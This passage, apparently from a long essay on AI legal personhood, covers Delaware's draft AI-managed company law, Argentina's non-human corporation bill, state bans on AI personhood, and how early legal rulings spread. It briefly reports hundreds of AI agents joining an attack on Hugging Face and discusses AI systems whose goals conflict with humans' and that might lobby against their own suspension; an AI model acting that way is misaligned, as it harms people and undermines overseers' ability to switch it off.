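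Courts can make an exception and refuse to apply another state's rule when it conflicts with strong local policy, and a state with a law against AI personhood could argue that an AIC conflicts with its policy. California already applies some of its own company rules to certain businesses formed elsewhere but run mainly from there. Registration would also be difficult, because officials would have to decide whether an AIC counts as an LLC, a corporation or something their forms do not cover. Owners of the first LLCs did not know whether states without an LLC law would respect their limited liability. That worry faded as more states passed such laws, an example of increasing returns in which each new law made LLCs safer to use.

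Section 8012(c) of the draft could speed up the spread of AICs beyond Delaware. It lets the committee make agreements with other regulators, in the United States or abroad, so that participants can operate in those places and companies authorised there can join Delaware's trial. The legislature would not have to vote on these agreements. Regulators elsewhere cannot waive their own statutes unless those statutes allow it, so the most likely partners are states with their own AI trial programmes, such as Texas. With even a few agreements, AICs would be operating in several states before Delaware had decided whether they worked.

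Federal tax held back the LLC for eleven years but is unlikely to delay the AIC. Since 1997 the IRS has generally taxed the owner of a single-owner domestic company directly, unless the company is a corporation or chooses otherwise. Congress may be a bigger obstacle. On 26 October 2026 James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor asking for documents on safety assessments and industry involvement. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that he warned the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives.

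### Companies that nobody owns

An AIC without a member dissolves, but existing company law may let a company continue without one. In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern began publishing an argument that a person could already create an LLC that no human owns or controls. The founder forms an ordinary LLC as its only member, adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to act on a particular program's output, and then resigns. The company keeps its contracts and bank account, and the program controls them in practice without being a legal person itself.

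Under many LLC statutes, a company dissolves after it has had no members for a set period, often 90 days. Bayern argued that some of these statutes let the operating agreement override this rule. A founder could also set up two LLCs that own each other, so that each always has a member.

Bayern's method depends on the statutes not forbidding it. A judge who found that a company had no people behind it might well conclude that the legislature never meant to allow this, and lawmakers could close the gap by adding a sentence to the law. Until then, the company could still do a lot of business, or harm. Courts could order an AI-operated LLC to pay damages or to stop doing something, as they can with any other LLC, according to an article on Technical.ly. But an order to pay achieves little if the company has no money and no owner.

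In May 2026 Argentina's government sent Congress a draft law that would replace the corporations law of 1972 and create a "non-human corporation", for which human shareholders are optional. President Javier Milei wants Argentina to attract AI ventures that prefer not to have a human board. *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (The Next Web, 2026) draws on legal analyses of the draft to report that even the most autonomous type of company would need a human legal representative for any act that requires a person's signature. It would also need a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation, and a human compliance officer wherever money-laundering rules apply. A director who configures or supervises the AI system would remain answerable for what it does.

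The promoter of an Argentine company would thus risk more at the start than the owner of an AIC. If "at formation" covers only the company's first debts, this comparison would not extend to later ones. Congress had not passed the bill as of early July 2026.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that removing an accountable human creates the sort of gap that company law exists to prevent. Milei had compared his plan to the Dutch East India Company, and Harari replied that the company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region as a private empire. The example fits imperfectly because humans ran that company, and it is better evidence of what can happen when a state gives any company great powers and little supervision. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, objected that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop. Under both countries'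 drafts, however, the company rather than the agent holds the property and signs the contracts.

### Is there a gap to fill?

Milei told his critics that regulators would find AI-run businesses easier to deal with if the law gave those businesses a named structure. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue much the same for Delaware. They write that a legal identity creates "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". They also argue that bans on AI-run businesses would probably fail, and that without a lawful home such businesses would move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. John Nay runs Norm Ai, which leads the state's private partnership on the plan. Delaware's Department of State declined to tell WHYY whether it is paying Norm Ai.

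The offshore argument has some force, and Argentina's bill supports it. The argument that injured people have no one to sue is weaker. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the Delaware committee that studied the issue, said that AI agents already make transactions and that no one is clearly accountable when things go wrong. But the tribunal in *Moffatt* and the Munich court in the Google case had little trouble identifying the responsible company, because each company had put its own software in front of the public. An AIC would give an injured person a defendant with limited funds in place of an owner who might have had more. It would help most where an agent has no identifiable owner, but an AIC by definition has one.

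The bill's supporters in Delaware describe the liability shield differently. Patibanda-Sanchez has said that "we're not trying to shield liability", only to define where it falls. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the bill's main drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that a company would join the trial to test an autonomous entity with a liability shield. Several law professors are unconvinced. David Hoffman called the plan "a solution in search of a problem", and Andrew Baker thought the shield too generous for the reasons given. Christopher Bruner objects that Delaware has no overall plan for handling the harm such companies might cause. Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, thinks the state would be irresponsible to ignore the subject, given how many businesses it hosts.

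Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez also appeal to history, writing that the modern corporation, the *series LLC* (an LLC with separate compartments for different assets) and the public benefit corporation all met opposition and then spread widely. Their list leaves out forms that did not spread widely, such as the low-profit limited liability company, which Vermont created in 2008 to attract charitable investment. Only a minority of states copied it, and North Carolina soon repealed its version. The form gave businesses little that an ordinary LLC did not, whereas the first LLCs offered a large tax saving. Whether AICs spread will probably depend on whether their liability shield is worth more to owners than the one an LLC already provides.

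### Many small companies, one model

One economic objection is about what would happen if AICs became common. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) carries the abstract of a paper by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank. He treats legal personhood for AI as a grant of limited liability and asks when the people involved would still have reason to take proper care. He worries about two differences between AI-run companies and ordinary firms. AI-run companies cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can split one business into many. Many of them also run on the same underlying model, so one defect can make them all fail together.

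A hypothetical business has $2 million in cash and 100 AI agents, each managing the stock of a different client. One agent makes a serious mistake that causes its client $1 million of harm. If a single company runs all the agents, the client gets paid in full. If the owner has split the business into 100 AICs with $20,000 each, the client can recover only $20,000, or 2% of the loss. A minimum capital rule for each company does not prevent this unless the minimum is very high.

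Insurance could cover the losses if the companies' mistakes were independent. Suppose 100 companies pay into a shared fund that holds $5 million, and each has a 1% chance a year of making a $1 million mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the fund will almost always cover the year's losses. Now suppose the companies all use the same model, and there is a 1% chance a year that a defect in it causes all of them to make the mistake at once. The average loss is still $1 million a year, but when the defect appears, the fund covers only $5 million of the $100 million lost.

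| | Independent mistakes | One defect in a shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm per year | $1 million | $1 million |
| When the fund runs out | more than five companies fail, about one year in 1,900 | all 100 fail, one year in 100 |
| Harm in such a year | $6 million or more | $100 million |
| Share the fund can pay | 83% at most | 5% |

Suppose the developer of the model could remove the defect by spending $300,000 a year on testing. The testing would be well worth the money because it would prevent an average of $1 million of harm a year. The 100 companies would not pay for it, because together they can lose only their $2 million, an average of $20,000 a year. Zucca argues that under current rules developers bear only a small part of the harm their defects cause. If this developer had to cover 5% of the $98 million that the companies could not pay, it would lose an average of $49,000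 a year, so it would also save money by skipping the tests.

The 5% figure comes from finance, where a lender that packages loans and sells them to investors must keep at least that share of the risk. Zucca uses it to show how far existing practice is from what companies run by AI agents would need. In his analysis, the developer should bear nearly all of the loss that these companies cannot pay, or the full harm if nobody can observe how carefully the developer tests.

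Raising the capital requirement may not solve the problem either. Insurance regulators use a standard that requires a firm to hold enough capital to survive 99.5% of years. In the example, if the defect had a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, the companies and their fund would need about $100 million between them. If the chance fell to 0.4%, the standard would require no capital for the disaster, so no one would gain from making the defect even rarer, although the average harm would still be $400,000 a year.

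These figures are for the worst case, since a real defect might affect only some of the companies, and clients would not all lose the same amount. It is still reasonable to plan for shared failure. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined in the attack on Hugging Face, though they had been exchanging messages.

Zucca would add up the liability of all companies under common control, make developers liable for defects in their models and require them to hold capital to cover that liability. The Delaware General Assembly's draft does none of this, but it requires each company to have "sufficient capital" for its business, and a strict official could use that requirement against an owner with 100 tiny companies. During the trial, the committee could also refuse such an owner, because every test needs its own application. If the company rules moved into ordinary state law without the committee, anyone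 eligible could form an AIC by filing a certificate, and the draft doesn't limit how many one owner may have.

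## Laws that forbid AI personhood in advance

Some American legislatures have tried to ensure that no AI system ever becomes a legal person. If their laws prove hard to undo, they will have locked in a position against recognising AI systems.

In 2022, Idaho passed the first law forbidding AI personhood. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) recounts that the law's sponsor, Representative Tammy Nichols, warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. The law was mainly a reaction to campaigns for the rights of animals and nature, and AI was one of several things it excluded from personhood.

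### Four state laws

*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026), a paper against AI personhood, reports that at least four states had bans in November 2026. The four are probably those below, although North Dakota's law is not quite a ban.

| State | What the law does | Whom it binds | What it covers besides AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho (2022) | AI "shall not be granted personhood" | not specified | animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements" |
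| North Dakota (2023) | defines "person" in a way that leaves out AI | anyone interpreting the state's statutes | anything else outside the definition, such as animals |
| Utah (2024) | forbids government bodies to "grant" or "recognize" legal personhood in AI | courts, the legislature, local councils, and agencies that make rules or decide cases | ten other categories, including animals, plants, land, water and weather |
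| Tennessee (2026) | excludes AI from the meaning of "person" | anyone applying Tennessee law | software, hardware and machines, but not animals or rivers |

Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) appears among the rules on who can be a party to a civil lawsuit, but its wording is not limited to courts. Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) is much more explicit about who must obey it. The Utah bill's sponsor, Representative Walt Brooks, said it identified personhood "as a human being, and that's it", but companies are still legal persons in Utah.

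North Dakota's bill began as a ban on granting personhood that would have covered even corporations. Lawmakers replaced the ban with a general definition of "person", and Liebman points out that the final law does not forbid granting personhood. A later statute could therefore give an AI system some legal status without contradicting that law. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* nevertheless reports that North Dakota "has done the same" as Idaho and Utah.

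Of the four laws, only Tennessee's is just about technology. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) explains that the bill would also stop AI from counting as "life" or a "natural person". AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Personhood Bill SB 837 2026* (2026) gives the votes as 26 to 6 in the Senate and 93 to 2 in the House, and another page on the site reports that the governor signed the bill in April.

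### Bills in other states

In *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Tony Rost, who runs a group concerned with AI consciousness, identifies laws or bills of this kind in at least nine states. Bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri (Missouri House of Representatives, *HB 721*) copy Utah's list of eleven categories. The sponsor of Washington's bill was responding to voters in Everett, who had given legal rights to the Snohomish River. Utah adopted its wording partly to stop lakes from having rights, and that wording could now become the American standard for laws on AI.

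Newer bills deal with AI alone and go further. Ohio's House Bill 469 would deny AI systems personhood and provide that none may "be considered to possess consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings". LegiList's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood* (2025) lists it as in committee since September 2025. Missouri's *HB 1746* would declare AI systems non-sentient for all purposes of state law and bar them from marrying. Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, said AI should have no more rights than a hammer. The bill passed the House 94 to 2, and JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) reported in April that it had cleared a Senate committee.

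When someone asked the sponsor of Ohio's bill how he could be sure that AI would never have inner experience, he answered "imago dei", meaning that human beings bear God's image. A legislature cannot settle by vote whether software feels anything, and it does not need to in order to decide software's legal status. The law already gives personhood to companies, which feel nothing, and withholds it from animals that can suffer. The clauses on consciousness therefore do little to prevent AI systems from becoming legal persons, and they are the parts of these bills most likely to turn out wrong.

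The AI LEAD Act, a bill in Congress, would define AI systems as products. That would not by itself rule out personhood, since people can own and sell companies, which are legal persons.

### Europe's "electronic persons"

The European Parliament considered the opposite policy first. In February 2017 it passed a resolution asking the European Commission to look at several ways of handling damage by robots, including treating the most sophisticated as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause" (quoted in Ehrett, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*). *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) explains that this would give victims someone to claim from if nobody could trace an accident to a particular human's fault. The resolution was only a request and changed no law.

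In April 2018, more than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics published an open letter opposing electronic personhood for robots. They thought the European Parliament had overestimated what robots could do. They also argued that no existing kind of personhood would fit, because a robot with a human's status would acquire human rights, and a company's status assumes that people direct it. Some critics suspected that manufacturers would use electronic persons to avoid paying for accidents.

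In October 2020, the European Parliament backed away from electronic personhood. Its resolution on liability for AI started from the premise that AI systems have no legal personality, and proposed that the people and companies operating them should pay for harm. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive then made manufacturers liable for defective AI systems. By then there was little need for electronic personhood, which no European country had tried.

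Novelli, Floridi and Sartor find in *AI as Legal Persons* that European rules on data privacy, liability and cybersecurity reinforce one another as obstacles to AI personhood, even though the EU has no equivalent of Utah's statute and Parliament's 2020 resolution was not a ban. Bell calls this embeddedness. A European government that wanted AI persons would have to work out how they fitted into all of these rules, whereas Idaho could quickly repeal its one-paragraph law.

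### One right or a bundle

How much a ban forbids depends on what personhood is. Novelli and colleagues describe two theories. On the *singularist* view, anything that can hold even one legal right or duty is a legal person, so personhood is all-or-nothing. On the *cluster* view, personhood is a large bundle that includes owning property, making contracts, suing and being liable, and the law can grant only part of it. Children, for example, are persons but cannot make most contracts for themselves.

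Utah defines legal personhood as "the legal rights and obligations" of an individual or of some other person. It does not specify whether having a single right is enough to count as a person. If it is, Utah's agencies and courts could not recognise any right for an AI system, even a right not to be treated cruelly. But the same section denies personhood to animals, and Utah punishes cruelty to animals. A judge could reconcile the two laws by adopting the cluster view, on which one right alone does not amount to personhood, or by reasoning that cruelty laws place duties on people without giving animals rights. Either way, the state could protect AI systems from cruelty, as it protects animals, without making AI systems persons.

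A ban also doesn't settle who pays when software causes harm, which is the question many of its supporters care most about. The sponsor of Oklahoma's ban wants to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". But the tribunal in *Moffatt* held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's misinformation without such a statute, and a company in Oklahoma could still argue under a ban that it had taken reasonable care. A ban also has little effect on AI companies' free-speech claims, because the companies don't base them on any rights of the chatbot.

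### How firmly a ban holds

An ordinary majority can repeal any of these laws, so Rost's claim that they close the question of AI personhood "permanently" is too strong. Even Utah's ban, which names the legislature among the bodies it binds, cannot stop a later legislature from changing the law. But none of the laws has a *sunset clause*, which would make it expire unless lawmakers renewed it, and a rule that is easy to repeal can last for decades, as *Brulotte* did. AI systems do not vote, and after a result like Tennessee's 93 to 2, few politicians will see much to gain from reopening the subject.

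Rost proposes that such laws either expire after ten years or require a review if a body such as the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reports that understanding of AI minds has materially changed. He warns that a ban can have effects beyond its wording. In 1996 Congress forbade the Centers for Disease Control to use certain funds to promote gun control. It did not ban research on gun violence, but funding for that research fell by 96%. The comparison is loose, since an agency has more reason to fear losing its budget than to fear a definition of "person", but officials who read a statute like Ohio's could well treat AI consciousness as a closed subject.

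A court might undo Utah's ban on AI personhood before the legislature does. The Nonhuman Rights Project, the animal rights organisation that brought the case of Happy the elephant, has challenged the law, arguing that it interferes with the courts' powers. Rost reported in June that the case was pending.

A state's ban applies only within that state, so it could conflict with the legal status of a company formed elsewhere. Idaho's law appears to protect every kind of business that the state recognised before July 2022, including ordinary LLCs that leave all their decisions to software. The AI-managed company in Delaware's draft bill is a new form, so it would not be protected. It might not need protection, though, because the legal person would be the company and not the AI agent. Utah's wording creates a subtler problem, because Delaware's bill would make the agent subject to the company's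 operating agreement. A Utah judge who enforced that agreement against the agent could be said to recognise a legal obligation of an AI system.

Liebman cites a 2024 article by Linda Halsey that urged Idaho to repeal its ban on AI personhood because the ban conflicts with the personhood of corporations run by AI. The conflict would be harder to avoid once a court had ruled, because the US Constitution requires states to enforce one another's final judgments even when they dislike the law behind them. If an AI-managed company won a debt case in Delaware, for example, a Utah court would have to help it collect.

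### Does the first right lead to the rest?

The main argument for banning AI personhood early is that it would be hard to stop at the first right. Erik Hoel is a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. They argue that almost any right granted to AI would lead towards a "rights monster" that leaves humans without power. They do not think current systems have the kind of consciousness that would entitle them to the status of a human being, but they expect pressure for rights to grow anyway.

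Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, explains why he expects granting AI some rights to lead quickly to more. People see a mind in a chatbot far more readily than in a company, and the chatbot can argue for its own rights. AI systems can also be copied, so if each had a vote, they would soon outvote humanity. And a company run by AI would start with all the rights companies already have, including the right to spend money on elections.

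The voting example has a small precedent in a 2018 referendum in Newark, Delaware, where one property manager cast 31 votes through separate LLCs. The episode supports Hoel's point about multiplying voters, but lawmakers later stopped companies from voting there, which shows that a legislature can take a right back. Software that managed a company's money would not hold the company's rights, but it would decide how to use the company's right to spend that money. The company's owner could replace the software, but nobody could do so in an LLC without members.

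A related fear, shared by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and others, is that rights would make it harder to justify switching off a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon (2026) respond to it in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*. They do not want rights for today's AI, but they imagine a future system with the same kind of personhood as a human being, including a right to go on existing. They argue that deleting the system might violate that right, but that suspending it would not if someone kept its weights and current state so that it could resume later. Suspension would restrict only its liberty, as quarantine and pre-trial detention restrict a human being's.

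American courts decide how much procedure the government owes someone by weighing the person's interest, the government's interest, the risk of a mistake, and the value of further safeguards. A suspended AI system would feel nothing and not age, so it would lose much less than a human prisoner does, while the danger to the public might be enormous. Alexander and Simon would therefore let the state suspend an AI system first and hold the hearing afterwards. A monitoring system without personhood would trigger the suspension, and a board of humans and AI persons would review it. A representative the suspended system had named in advance would argue its side.

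This answer is convincing for short suspensions. But Alexander and Simon accept that a suspension that never ends amounts to deletion, and some systems might never become safe to restart. The state would again have to choose between those systems' right to exist and human safety. Their argument also concerns what the law would permit, whereas Hoel and Aguirre worry about who would have the power to change it. AI persons with money and persuasive skill could campaign for longer hearings and fewer suspensions.

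Alexander and Simon see no problem with AI-run companies, since a state can dissolve a company it created. Someone would still have to switch off the software, but the software would have no right to object.

In contrast to the slope argument, *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that giving AI systems some legal rights could make people safer. Salib and Goldstein expect advanced AI systems to have goals that conflict with ours, and think that letting the systems own property and make contracts would give them more to gain from trade than from violence. This depends on people continuing to have something the systems want, which becomes less certain as the systems become more capable.

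The slippery slope works differently under the two theories of personhood. On the singularist view, a legislature that lets an AI system hold money to pay for damage has already made it a person. Campaigners can then ask why it lacks the rights other persons have. Their argument relies on two different meanings of "person", but it could still persuade people, so a ban on the word makes some sense as a defence.

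On the cluster view, each further right needs its own justification, so a reason to let software hold an insurance fund does not justify letting it vote. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Debatable AI Persons*, considers intermediate options such as protections like those for animals. The disadvantage of the cluster view is that no clear line marks when an AI system has been given too many rights. A legislature could also grant right after right without ever using the word "person", so a ban on personhood would be a poor defence against this. Hoel and Aguirre's proposal that humans must keep control of AI systems would work better, because it applies whatever the systems' legal status is called.

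The history of corporations fits the cluster view better, because corporations have gained some of the rights that people have but not all of them. They have still gained far more rights than anyone planned.

### Why judges will face the question anyway

In *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI*, Forrest (2024) argues that American law has never had a single definition of a person and that judges will have to deal with parties who want to define AI's status. She expects harder cases than Thaler's. She thinks an AI should get the benefit of the doubt when nobody can tell whether it is sentient, but she would limit its rights because a sentient AI with unlimited freedom of speech could manipulate people on a huge scale.

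Novelli and colleagues doubt that courts would recognise an AI as a legal person without legislation, at least until AI systems had exercised rights and filled social roles for a long time. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) concludes that most legal systems could grant AI legal personality but none has to, and that all should refrain for now. If both are right, judges will mostly refuse claims of AI personhood even without a ban.

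Courts may need new reasons to refuse AI systems personhood. Ehrett recounts that a New York appeals court refused it to two chimpanzees partly because chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties. That reason would be weaker against an AI system that kept its contracts and paid its debts. A judge in Tennessee could simply cite the state's statute against AI personhood, so the first careful opinions on the question will probably come from states that have no ban.

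## Which early AI decisions are most likely to spread

*Santa Clara* and *Zeran* are famous because they spread. Lawyers have forgotten thousands of other rulings from the same decades, so these two cases are poor evidence of how often an early ruling matters later. Scholars who have studied large numbers of rulings have found that most lose their influence over time.

### How quickly most rulings fade

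Landes and Posner (1976), in *Legal Precedent*, sampled 658 decisions, about one in ten of those that federal courts of appeals issued between January 1974 and the summer of 1975, and recorded the age of the cases they cited. Half of the citations to Supreme Court rulings were to cases less than ten years old. For other courts' rulings, the median age was just over four years. Courts now write more opinions, so there are more recent cases to cite, and Landes and Posner also adjusted for the number of opinions from each past year. After this adjustment, precedents in most fields lost between 2% and 7% of their value a year. At 5%, a ruling loses half its value in about fourteen years.

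Below the Supreme Court, rulings on torts and contracts lost about 4% a year, while rulings on civil rights lost about 32%. The civil rights figure comes from only 43 cases, but it may be a guide to AI law, which is young and growing fast, as civil rights law was then.

*The Citation and Depreciation of U.S. Supreme Court Precedent* (Black and Spriggs, 2013) found an even steeper decline. Between a ruling's first and twentieth years, the Supreme Court's citations to it fell by about 81%, and citations by the courts of appeals fell by about 85%. According to Lee Epstein's review for Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship, the study covered all 6,299 decisions the Court issued between its 1946 and 2004 terms, and much of the decline came in the first few years.

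Black and Spriggs also tested what makes some rulings last longer and found little support for most of the likely explanations. Constitutional rulings faded about as fast as rulings on statutes. Rulings that the Court had often interpreted faded more slowly, which fits the theory of increasing returns, but that advantage was modest and mostly disappeared after about ten years.

Citations are an imperfect measure of influence. Landes and Posner point out that a precedent could be so clear that nobody litigates the question again, so judges would hardly ever cite it. They thought such precedents were rare, but a locked-in rule could be one of them. For example, few lawyers today would argue that a corporation cannot claim equal protection.

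### How often Congress steps in

Legislatures can also override a ruling. Christiansen and Eskridge (2014), in *Congressional Overrides of Supreme Court Statutory Interpretation Decisions, 1967–2011*, looked for every federal law in that period that changed the effect of a Supreme Court ruling on a statute, using committee reports and the decisions' later history on Westlaw, a legal research service. They found 286 overrides of 275 decisions, or about six decisions a year. In most cases, Congress was updating a field such as bankruptcy or copyright and replaced old rulings along the way, rather than rebuking the Court.

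Overrides have since become much rarer. Hasen (2013), in *End of the Dialogue?*, counts an average of twelve in each two-year Congress from 1975 to 1990, 5.8 in the 1990s, and 2.8 from 2001 to 2012. Christiansen and Eskridge date the decline later, finding 86 overridden decisions between 1991 and the end of 1998, many of them not identified in committee reports, and a sharp drop after that. Hasen blames the drop on polarisation between the parties. Christiansen and Eskridge doubt that polarisation fully explains it, because by their count overrides were most common in the 1990s, when Congress was already more polarised than in the 1980s. On either count, a court that leaves an AI question to Congress today is less likely to get an answer than it would have been thirty years ago.

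Whether Congress overrides a ruling also depends on who wants the override. A federal agency played a noticeable part in 70% of the overrides that Christiansen and Eskridge studied, and Congress took the agency's side in three-quarters of those cases. Very few overrides helped prisoners or poor people. Overrides were more likely after a close vote among the justices or an invitation from one of them to Congress, though these are only correlations. An AI ruling that frustrates a federal agency is therefore a better candidate for an override than one that hurts scattered chatbot users.

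A ruling may keep its influence even after a legislature overrides it. In *After the Override*, Broughman and Widiss compared three groups of Supreme Court decisions: those the Court later overruled, those Congress overrode, and similar decisions that neither had changed. They counted citations from five years before the change to ten years after it, excluding those that warned against relying on the decision. Citations to overruled decisions dropped quickly, while citations to overridden decisions declined about as slowly as citations to decisions that still stood. Widiss calls overridden decisions that continue to be cited in this way *shadow precedents*.

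Widiss (2020), in *Communication Breakdown*, attributes much of the continued citation of overridden precedents to research tools. Westlaw and Lexis rely mainly on later judges to report that a precedent has lost its force, so they take more than four years on average to flag an overridden one. Some later citations are proper, since an override may replace only part of a ruling, but others are mistakes. In 2008 Congress rejected the Supreme Court's strict reading of "disability", but Widiss found judges still applying the old reading several years later, sometimes without mentioning the new law.

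It is unclear whether constitutional rulings are harder for Congress to undo than rulings on statutes, though in theory they should be. Law & Liberty's *Constitutional Overrides?* summarises a count of 41 cases in which the Supreme Court under Chief Justice William Rehnquist struck down acts of Congress. Congress overrode 12 of those rulings, or 29%, compared with under 10% in studies of rulings on statutes. Emenaker's *Constitutional Interpretation and Congressional Overrides* argues that people who fear an all-powerful Court wrongly assume that policymaking stops when judges strike down a law.

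The comparison makes Congress look more responsive to court rulings than it is. Many of these overrides presumably left the constitutional ruling in place and pursued the original aim by other means. Congress also had a reason to try again because it had written all the laws in question, whereas most rulings on statutes interest few legislators. *The Influence of Congressional Preferences on Legislative Overrides of Supreme Court Decisions* supports the idea that motive matters, finding that between 1946 and 1990 Congress was more likely to override a ruling the further that ruling was from the views of the legislators whose votes were decisive.

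### One rule in 461 cases

In *The Evolution of a Legal Rule*, Niblett, Posner and Shleifer (2010) tested whether state courts come to agree on a rule once enough of them have considered it. They studied the *economic loss rule*, under which a person who has suffered only a financial loss cannot sue for it in tort, the law of wrongs outside contract. If a builder fits windows carelessly and they let in rain, the owner has to rely on the contract to recover the cost of refitting them. If the rain also ruins the furniture, the owner can sue in tort. The same rule is the main reason American product liability would mostly not cover a disastrous trade by an AI agent.

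Niblett and colleagues read 461 state appeals decisions about building disputes from 1970 to 2005. They recorded whether each court applied the rule or made an exception, and whether the exception was one most states accept, such as fraud, or one other states reject. Courts made exceptions in 171 cases, including 57 where the exception was one other states reject.

For about twenty years exceptions became rarer, and the states seemed to be converging. From the mid-1990s, exceptions became more common again. Niblett and colleagues admit that ten years earlier they would have reported that nearly every state had accepted the rule with its usual exceptions. Instead, they found no convergence on any version of it. Colorado's courts, for example, let homeowners sue careless builders in tort, while courts in neighbouring Utah did not.

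Niblett and colleagues attribute the disagreement to plaintiffs who tried new claims when the old ones failed, to the parties' relative economic power, and to federal rulings that did not bind state courts. New technology does not explain it, because building methods hardly changed in those years. Whether a chatbot is a product is also a question of state law, and chatbots change much faster than building methods, so a few years of agreement among the first courts would be weak evidence that the question was settled.

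### Why some rulings spread anyway

Marc Galanter's essay *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) is the classic account of how repeat players influence which cases a higher court decides.

Suppose a company faces 100 similar claims of $1 million each. While the law is unclear, it can settle each claim for half, for a total of $50 million. It can also take one claim to an appeals court whose ruling decides all the others, and pay $100 million if it loses or nothing if it wins. Against a very sympathetic plaintiff, it has only a 30% chance of winning, so an appeal would cost $70 million on average. Settling the other 99 claims would cost $49.5 million, so the company would save money by paying that plaintiff anything up to $20.5 million to drop a $1 million claim. Against a weaker plaintiff, it has an 80% chance of winning and an appeal would cost $20 million on average, so it should refuse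 to settle. Unbiased judges who hear only the weaker plaintiff's case may well write a rule that suits the company.

Galanter presented his argument as speculation, though Niblett and colleagues' finding about economic power gives it some support. The argument fits AI companies imperfectly because some of their opponents are repeat players too. For example, OpenAI may find it harder to settle with the states suing it than with a single family.

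Eugene Volokh, in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), asks how a first decision can make a second more likely even if many supporters of the first oppose the second. The first may make the second cheaper. If Delaware sets up a committee and a registry for a trial of AI-managed companies, it will already have paid for much of what a permanent scheme needs. A first decision may also create a group with the money and motive to lobby for the next. Section 230, for example, helped online platforms become such a group.

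Volokh's article also describes how laws can change people's opinions. Some people judge what is acceptable by what is legal, so a voter who sees software legally managing companies may come to think of it as normal. Another mechanism is pressure for equal treatment. If a court protects a chatbot's poem, the company's lawyers will ask why the same chatbot's medical advice should get less protection. The court can reject that argument, but it then has to find a principled distinction between the two.

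Frederick Schauer's *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006) explains why the first case may also produce a poor rule. A judge who makes a rule while deciding one dispute tends to assume that the dispute is typical of those the rule will govern, and it may not be. A rule made in *Garcia* on whether a language model's words are speech would also have covered translations, tax advice and computer code. Legislators can look at many examples before they write a rule, though they too may have unrepresentative ones in mind. The sponsor of Idaho's ban on AI personhood was thinking of orangutans and trees. The case selection that Galanter describes makes Schauer's problem worse, because the first case to reach a higher court may be one that a company chose for its unusual facts.

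### Five tests

These studies and arguments suggest five questions to ask about an early decision. Two concern how far it could spread.

- *Is its category general?* Landes and Posner expected a broad principle of liability to outlast a ruling that railways must post flagmen at certain crossings, because a broad principle still applies after the details change.
- *Do repeat players gain from extending it?* If they do, somebody will keep bringing the ruling to new judges.

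The other three concern how long it would last.

- *Is its ground constitutional?* Constitutional rulings do not attract citations for longer, but legislators can only work around them.
- *Do others come to rely on it?* This is what Bell means by embeddedness, extended to contracts, insurance and products.
- *Who can reverse it, and at what cost?* The cost includes the political effort, which can be large even when the legal step is easy.

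The table applies the tests to the two historical cases and the seven AI questions. Where an AI question is still open, the table rates the answer in the first column as if a court or legislature with real authority had adopted it. A high rating always means a greater chance of spreading or lasting.

| Decision | General category | Repeat players gain | Constitutional ground | Others rely on it | Cost of reversal |
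|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporations have constitutional rights | high: "person", with no stated limit | high: any large company | high: Fourteenth Amendment | high: newspapers, universities, charities | high: needs the Supreme Court or an amendment |
| Platforms are immune for users' posts (*Zeran*) | high: nearly any claim about users' content | high: AOL and its successors | low: a statute | high: sites that do not check each post | medium: Congress can act, and has once |
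| Chatbot output is protected speech | high: any rule on what a model may write | high: AI companies | high: First Amendment | low: no appeals court has decided it | high: Congress cannot repeal it |
| A chatbot is a third party to a conversation | high: lawsuits, police searches, secrets | medium: prosecutors gain, AI companies lose | medium: close to Fourth Amendment doctrine | low: users can change tools or settings | medium: Congress restored some privacy after *Miller* |
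| An AI agent can manage a company | medium: one type of company, but with wide terms such as "agent" | high: owners, and states that collect fees | low: a draft statute | low: no company has this form yet | medium: simple to repeal, but owners would object |
| A chatbot is a product | medium: design, but not ideas | medium: plaintiffs' lawyers gain, AI companies lose | low: state injury law | medium: insurers and product designers | medium: easy in a US state, hard in the EU |
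| AI can never be a legal person | high: potentially any right or duty | low: no industry needs it | low: statutes | low: few contracts or products depend on it | medium: an ordinary vote that few politicians want |
| A company answers for its software | medium: many harms, under separate rules | low: most companies want it narrower | low: statutes and private law | medium: contracts and insurance | low: an ordinary statute |
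| AI cannot be an inventor or author | low: particular words in particular statutes | low: applicants can name a person | low: statutes | medium: ownership starts from a human creator | low: an ordinary statute |

### The ranking and its weak points

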